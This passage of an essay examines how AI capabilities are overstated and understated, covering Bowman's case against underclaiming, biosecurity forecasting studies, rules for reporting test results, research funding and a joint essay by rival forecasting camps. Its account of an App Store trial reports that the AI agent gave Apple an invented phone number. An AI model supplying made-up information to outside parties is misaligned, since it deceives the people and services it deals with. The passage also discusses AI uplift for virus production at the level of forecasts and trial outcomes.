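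Paper counts also don't measure who gets money and computers, which was another of Chollet's complaints. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated even before the current boom. Work involving private companies was narrower and more influential than academic work. It concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing, and paid less attention to other methods, to health and to the effects of AI on society. Emily Bender and colleagues complained in 2021 that the industry's focus on large language models was drawing researchers away from cheaper directions.

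A field can become too narrow even if everyone in it has accurate beliefs. Klinger and colleagues discuss an economic model in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even if society would benefit from continued work on an alternative. Working on the dominant technology benefits researchers now, while most of the benefit of the alternative would go to other people later. Correcting the hype would therefore not be enough to broaden the field.

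Six months after the podcast, OpenAI's o3 language model did well on the test that Chollet had offered as evidence of a plateau. That makes language models look much less like an "off-ramp". Chollet's supporters can answer that reasoning models were one of the new ideas the field needed, and that a more varied field might have found them earlier. The estimate of five to ten years is a guess, because nobody can rerun the past decade to check it.

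### When critics deny what users can see

Bowman makes two arguments against underclaiming. The first is that critics who underclaim lose the trust of people who can see a system working. Some critics stress a system's limits, hoping companies will stop using it, but a system may be both useful and harmful, especially if the person who operates it is not the one it harms.

Bowman supports this with reasoning but doesn't measure anyone's trust. One could test it by giving some operators a sweeping criticism and others a specific one, then seeing which leads to more changes. Specific criticism has worked at least once. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured racial and gender bias in commercial facial recognition, and Thais credits their study with pushing the companies involved to make their systems safer. They didn't need to argue that facial recognition was useless in general. But a single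 success doesn't show that broader criticism fails, and "it doesn't work" is the right criticism of a product meant to detect criminality from a face.

Critics can also lose credibility when their evidence goes out of date. In 2024 Thais wrote that language models did much worse than people on the planning test PlanBench. In September of that year, o1-preview solved nearly all of the test's standard block-stacking problems. A reader who tried the new model might have discounted the rest of Thais's argument, including the parts about bias and untested products, which the new result did not affect.

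The two errors also reinforce each other. In 2015 Elon Musk called self-driving "almost" a solved problem, and in 2017 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the industry could achieve it right away. By 2022, after years of missed promises, the backlash included the claim that "self-driving cars are going nowhere", but a few years later Waymo was running driverless taxis in several cities. Bowman thinks such scepticism is understandable. If impressive results usually lead to disappointment, it is rational to doubt the next one. Some of the harm from underclaiming may therefore be a delayed effect of hype.

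### Preparing too late, or for the wrong thing

Bowman's second argument is that people who hear only about AI's failures won't prepare for its successes. He mentions the computer scientist Andrew Ng's remark that worrying about the dangers of AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Work on safety and regulation takes years, so it has to start before the systems that need it exist. Bowman also accepts that if the fears rest on a misunderstanding of where the technology is going, correcting it would free a lot of money and talent for better uses.

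Biological weapons are a good test of this argument because being late could be disastrous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic, whether accidental or deliberate, with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

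Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. But the institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

The risk didn't necessarily jump to 1.5%. Someone who expected the milestone after 2030 and had to imagine it by early 2026 probably pictured a world where AI was improving much faster in general. Some of the extra risk in the forecast may come from other abilities AI would have in that world.

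The experts' estimates give an idea of how much harm late preparation could do. They put the risk at 1.25% in a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. On these figures, having both safeguards in place for that year would prevent at least 850 deaths on average (0.85% of 100,000).

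These are only forecasts of harm. The study shows that informed people underestimated AI, but it does not show that anyone prepared too late as a result, or why they were wrong. Most of the experts specialized in biology, so they may not have kept up with the latest models. There is no sign that an AI researcher had told them such abilities were impossible.

A second study by the same institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found the opposite error. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus that researchers often use. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models from summer 2025. Before they knew the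 results, 77 forecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a small benefit. But if the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 people in that group should have succeeded. The superforecasters, who had been among the most pessimistic about AI in mathematics, made the most accurate forecasts here, and the virologists made the least accurate.

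The two results are compatible, because knowing how to fix an experiment is different from having the manual skill to carry it out. A general correction towards optimism or pessimism would not have helped, because the experts in the first study underestimated what a model could do on a test, while the forecasters in the second overestimated how much models would help beginners with lab work. After hearing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, and nine raised it. Lowering the estimate may have been reasonable for models from mid-2025, but newer models could help beginners more. The forecasters expected the success rate with AI to rise to 11% by 2030.

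### The case for erring on the side of caution

Critics of hype can accept all of this and still argue that understating AI is the safer mistake. Someone who waits a year for a useful tool can still benefit from it later. A person who loses a job or a welfare payment because of a faulty system may never recover the loss, and probably had no say in the system's use. The argument is strong for individual products, since a cautious buyer can test them again later. It is weaker for research programmes, which may lose their staff and funding in the meantime, and for safeguards, which must be ready before the danger arrives.

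People who urge caution about AI can also exaggerate its abilities. Thais cites Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, as observing that critics as well as developers describe AI in magical or superhuman terms. A critic who warns that a chatbot will soon manipulate whole populations accepts the company's account of how powerful it is, but considers that power bad instead of good. The company can tolerate the warning because it also advertises the product. The forecasts for the laboratory trial show that people with good reasons to worry about a danger can still overestimate what today's AI adds to it.

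Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes Vinsel's related complaint from 2024 that academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology often study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet and which can't have caused those harms. Because attention is limited, this leaves fewer people to examine the older systems already used to decide who gets a job or a benefit. But a rule of studying only existing harms would conflict with Bowman's second argument, because nobody would work on screening orders for synthetic DNA until someone had used AI to start an epidemic.

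## How to report a limit accurately

Most misleading claims about limits start from a real test result, so the easiest remedy is to describe that result fully. Bowman proposes that anyone who reports that a model failed a test should make clear what kind of model it was, whether it is significantly less capable than the state of the art, and whether someone built the test to trick that model or a similar one. The proposal is modelled on the "Bender Rule", under which language researchers should name the languages they studied.

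Authors who followed Bowman's rule could still have cited Jia and Liang's 2017 result on reading comprehension, but they would have had to add that the systems it tested were old.

### Should successes follow the same rule?

Bowman applies the rule only to failures. Developers try to make each new generation of models repeat the successes of the last one and avoid its failures, so reports of failure go out of date faster. He also thinks peer reviewers already keep exaggerated claims of success in check to a significant extent, though he accepts that a matching rule for successes could help.

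Reports of failure go out of date faster than reports of success, which is a good reason to ask about the state of the art only when a model fails. But the other two questions apply to successes too. Readers need to know which model succeeded and whether someone designed the setup around the test, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. Reviewers don't catch problems very reliably, since hundreds of papers with data leakage got past them.

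A fair rule for successes would therefore require reporting which model succeeded, whether it had help that ordinary users wouldn't have, and whether it could have seen the questions or close copies of them in training.

### What else to include

Authors should give the date of the test as well as the date of the paper, preferably in the abstract, because many readers read only the abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor found a test date in only 18% of the papers whose full text they examined. The figure was 28% in medicine and 5% in programming.

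They should also describe the elicitation, including settings that seem unimportant, because small losses add up. If nine settings each reduce performance by 5% and the effects multiply, the model achieves only 63% of what it could. If each reduces it by 10%, the model achieves 39%. Real settings interact, so the calculation is only an illustration, but few readers could correct for the loss even roughly. Only about 1% of the papers disclosed every setting that applied to their model.

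A low score means little if people also get low scores. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that process images and found that only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, one stated a time limit for the human participants and one stated the screen resolution. Without such details, we can't tell whether the people and the models had an equal chance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to describe any important differences between the human test and the AI test. It asks those without a human baseline to explain why and give another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models.

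Authors should distinguish between what a model did not do and what it cannot do. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, recommends stating both the claim that the evidence supports and a stronger claim that it does not support. Li is writing about reports of scientific discoveries, but the advice works equally well for failures. For example, authors could write, "The model solved none of these 50 problems in one attempt each; we have not shown that it would fail with more attempts."

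An author who wants to say that AI "cannot" do something should name a result that would prove the claim wrong. If no result could, the claim is probably about the meaning of a word.

A claim about the future needs a probability and a deadline so that others can score it. A good scoring method rewards honesty. The Brier score, for example, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a critic privately thinks there is a 70% chance that no model will pass a certain test by the end of 2027. If she says 70%, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 95%, she expects 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27, which is worse.

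Finally, someone should rerun the test on newer models. Authors can make this easy by publishing their code and scoring rules, and keeping some questions private so that developers can't train on them. Bowman recommends building tools that apply an existing analysis to a new model with little extra work. Reviewers could ask for one rerun before publication, because months may have passed since the original test.

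### Two claims rewritten

Gringras and Salahshoor's hypothetical study of GPT-4o mini concluded that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. An author could correct that conclusion as follows (the results are invented for illustration).

| Change | New wording |
|---|---|
| Name the model | GPT-4o mini fails at clinical diagnosis. |
| Replace the verdict with the result | GPT-4o mini gave the correct diagnosis in 52 of 100 written cases. |
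| Add the date and settings | In March 2026, GPT-4o mini gave the correct diagnosis in 52 of 100 written cases, with one simple prompt and no tools or web search. |
| Add comparisons | *Add:* Doctors averaged 70 under the same conditions. Much stronger models were available, but we did not test them. |
| Say what remains unknown | *Add:* We do not know how those models would do, or how GPT-4o mini would do with a search tool. |
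| Make a forecast | *Add:* We see an 80% chance that a publicly available model will score at least 70 on new cases of this kind by the end of 2027. |

The new version is longer, but the criticism is just as strong. A hospital that uses GPT-4o mini learns much more from it than from the original. A journalist could still write a striking headline, such as "Small AI model from 2024 missed nearly half of diagnoses". Journalists can also look up a paper in Gringras and Salahshoor's online tool, FrontierLag, to see how far the tested model was behind the best one.

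The claim that "AI can build and publish an app by itself" is an example of an overstated success. It could easily have come from a real experiment that Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. They asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, and it succeeded.

"AI" should be replaced with the system's name, Claude Opus 4.6 running in an agent program called OpenClaw. "Can" should become "did, once", because a system that succeeds only 20% of the time could still succeed in a single trial. "By itself" should be removed, because the agent forgot where its login details were and needed help, and people also had to step in where Apple requires a human. "An app" should become "a simple app", because the researchers mainly wanted to know whether the agent could handle Apple's forms and review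 process.

An accurate version would be: "In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store in a single trial, with some human help. The trial cost about $1,000, mostly for checking on the app's status, and the agent gave Apple an invented phone number. The trial does not show how often this would work or whether the agent could publish a more complicated app." This version still supports the researchers' warning that app stores could soon receive thousands of automated submissions.

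### Cost, withdrawn models and moving targets

Many academics can't afford to test the newest models properly. When an Anthropic researcher had Claude write a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run), that one task cost about $20,000. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that unless grants cover access, only a few rich laboratories with close ties to industry will be able to test AI at its best.

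Under Bowman's rule, researchers can test an older model as long as they say how it compares with the newest one. Gringras and Salahshoor consider three items on their 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, essential: the exact model version, whether the paper is about the best available AI or a particular class of product, and whether reasoning was turned on. Reporting all three takes about two sentences.

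Researchers can also test a strong model on a random sample of the questions. Suppose an old model got 50% of 1,000 questions right. Testing a much better model on 100 of them would measure its score to within about 10 points. That is too rough to rank similar models, but it would easily reveal a jump to 90%.

Companies may also withdraw a model before the paper about it appears. If researchers report the exact version and test date and share the saved answers, others can at least check the scoring. Others can also repeat part of the study if it includes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep.

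For clinical trials, Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers either specify the newest model when they register the trial and adapt later, or treat the model as a replaceable part. But if a trial changes models halfway through, it tests each one on only half the patients, so the evidence about each is weaker.

A more serious worry, raised by critics of the industry, is that if only the latest system counts, a company can dismiss every criticism by saying that the new version has fixed the problem. A precise report makes this harder because it identifies the test that the new version would have to pass. The company has the model and the money, so it is reasonable to expect it to run the test and publish the result. An old model is also the right one to test if people still use it, and a person who lost a welfare payment because of last year's system has just as much reason to complain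 after a new version replaces it.

### Do reporting rules work?

No one seems to have directly tested whether Bowman's rule changes what authors write. The odds that an abstract would generalize to AI as a whole rose every year after he proposed it, but most of the authors worked outside his field and may never have heard of it.

Medicine provides some indirect evidence. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that among records naming a model, the share that also specified the version or gave equivalent details rose from 38% in 2023 to 74% in 2026. Reporting guidelines may have contributed, but so may the growing number of versions, which made "ChatGPT" alone obviously inadequate. Randomized trials still specified the version only half the time, although CONSORT-AI, a guideline for trials of AI, requires it. Guidelines evidently have limited effect when journals don't enforce them, and Bin Tareaf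 and colleagues want editors to check compliance at submission.

There is even less evidence on newer standards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports by three AI developers with the STREAM standard and found that the reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently. But the reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM came out, so they provide a baseline for measuring its effect, not evidence of that effect.

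Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028. They point out that even a clear improvement by then wouldn't show that their checklist had caused it. They also need to settle what the checklist requires. Journals that used their template would reject papers that omit the model version or test date, but the date isn't one of the three essential items above that their paper proposes.

### What funders can do

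Better wording won't help an approach that nobody funds. A funder can protect against shared mistakes by reserving a small part of its budget for unpopular approaches. In the worked example about Programmes A and B, a field that started out slightly too pessimistic never tried B. Suppose a funder reserves 50 of the 1,000 projects for B. If B is worse, this produces five fewer successes on average. If B is better, the trials have about a 90% chance of going well enough to persuade the field to switch.

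Spreading the reserve across many programmes makes it less useful. If ten unpopular programmes share the 50 projects, each gets five trials. A better programme then has a 68% chance of looking good enough to continue, but each worse one still has a 32% chance. Choosing a few programmes and testing each one properly is probably wiser, especially if they include those that people rejected on little evidence.

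Funders can also ask for forecasts before the results are known. Almost any result can seem obvious afterwards, and a recorded forecast shows whether it was. The Social Science Prediction Platform collects such forecasts for studies in economics and related fields. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which had received 53,298 forecasts. For the 66 projects with results, the average forecast was a good guide to which interventions had larger effects, but forecasters overestimated the effects. Experts in a field were no more accurate than other academics, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. *Predicting replicability* (2021) reports that researchers can predict, with varying accuracy, which published findings will hold up when others repeat the study.

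These results come from social science, and AI forecasters have mostly made the opposite error of expecting too little. Even so, a funder could learn a lot by asking each reviewer how likely a project is to reach a stated goal, then comparing the forecasts with the results. It should also fund a few randomly chosen projects with low average forecasts, because otherwise it would never find out which of those forecasts were wrong.

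### Writing down what both camps accept

*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" both came out in April 2025, with very different outlooks. The second, an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any. In November they published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft, which the others revised until they agreed with it.

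The essay lists eleven points of agreement. All the authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every ability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. None would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed that companies should be open about their safety measures, that independent auditors should test AI systems, and that governments need more technical expertise.

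They still disagreed about what high scores mean. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* forecast AI that could do virtually everything people do, with median dates between 2030 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan have also written in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, about why a middle ground is hard to find.

The joint essay in Asterisk gives an unusually clear account of where the two sides differ, but much of what they agree on is too vague to be judged right or wrong. Hardly any outcome could contradict a statement that something is "possible" or would not be surprising. One of the firmer predictions was that in early 2029 AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". Six months after the essay was published, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Whether that refutes the prediction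 depends on whether mathematics counts as science and how independently the AI must work, and the essay defines neither.

Other groups have tried different forms of cooperation. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for strategies that people could support despite disagreeing about advanced AI. The App Store experiment was run by CRUX, a group of 17 researchers with a range of expectations about AI's future, including Kapoor and Narayanan. Running a test together is probably more useful than negotiating a statement, because the participants have to agree in advance on what counts as success. The two camps said in their joint essay that they were also working on measures that would show which of their futures was approaching.
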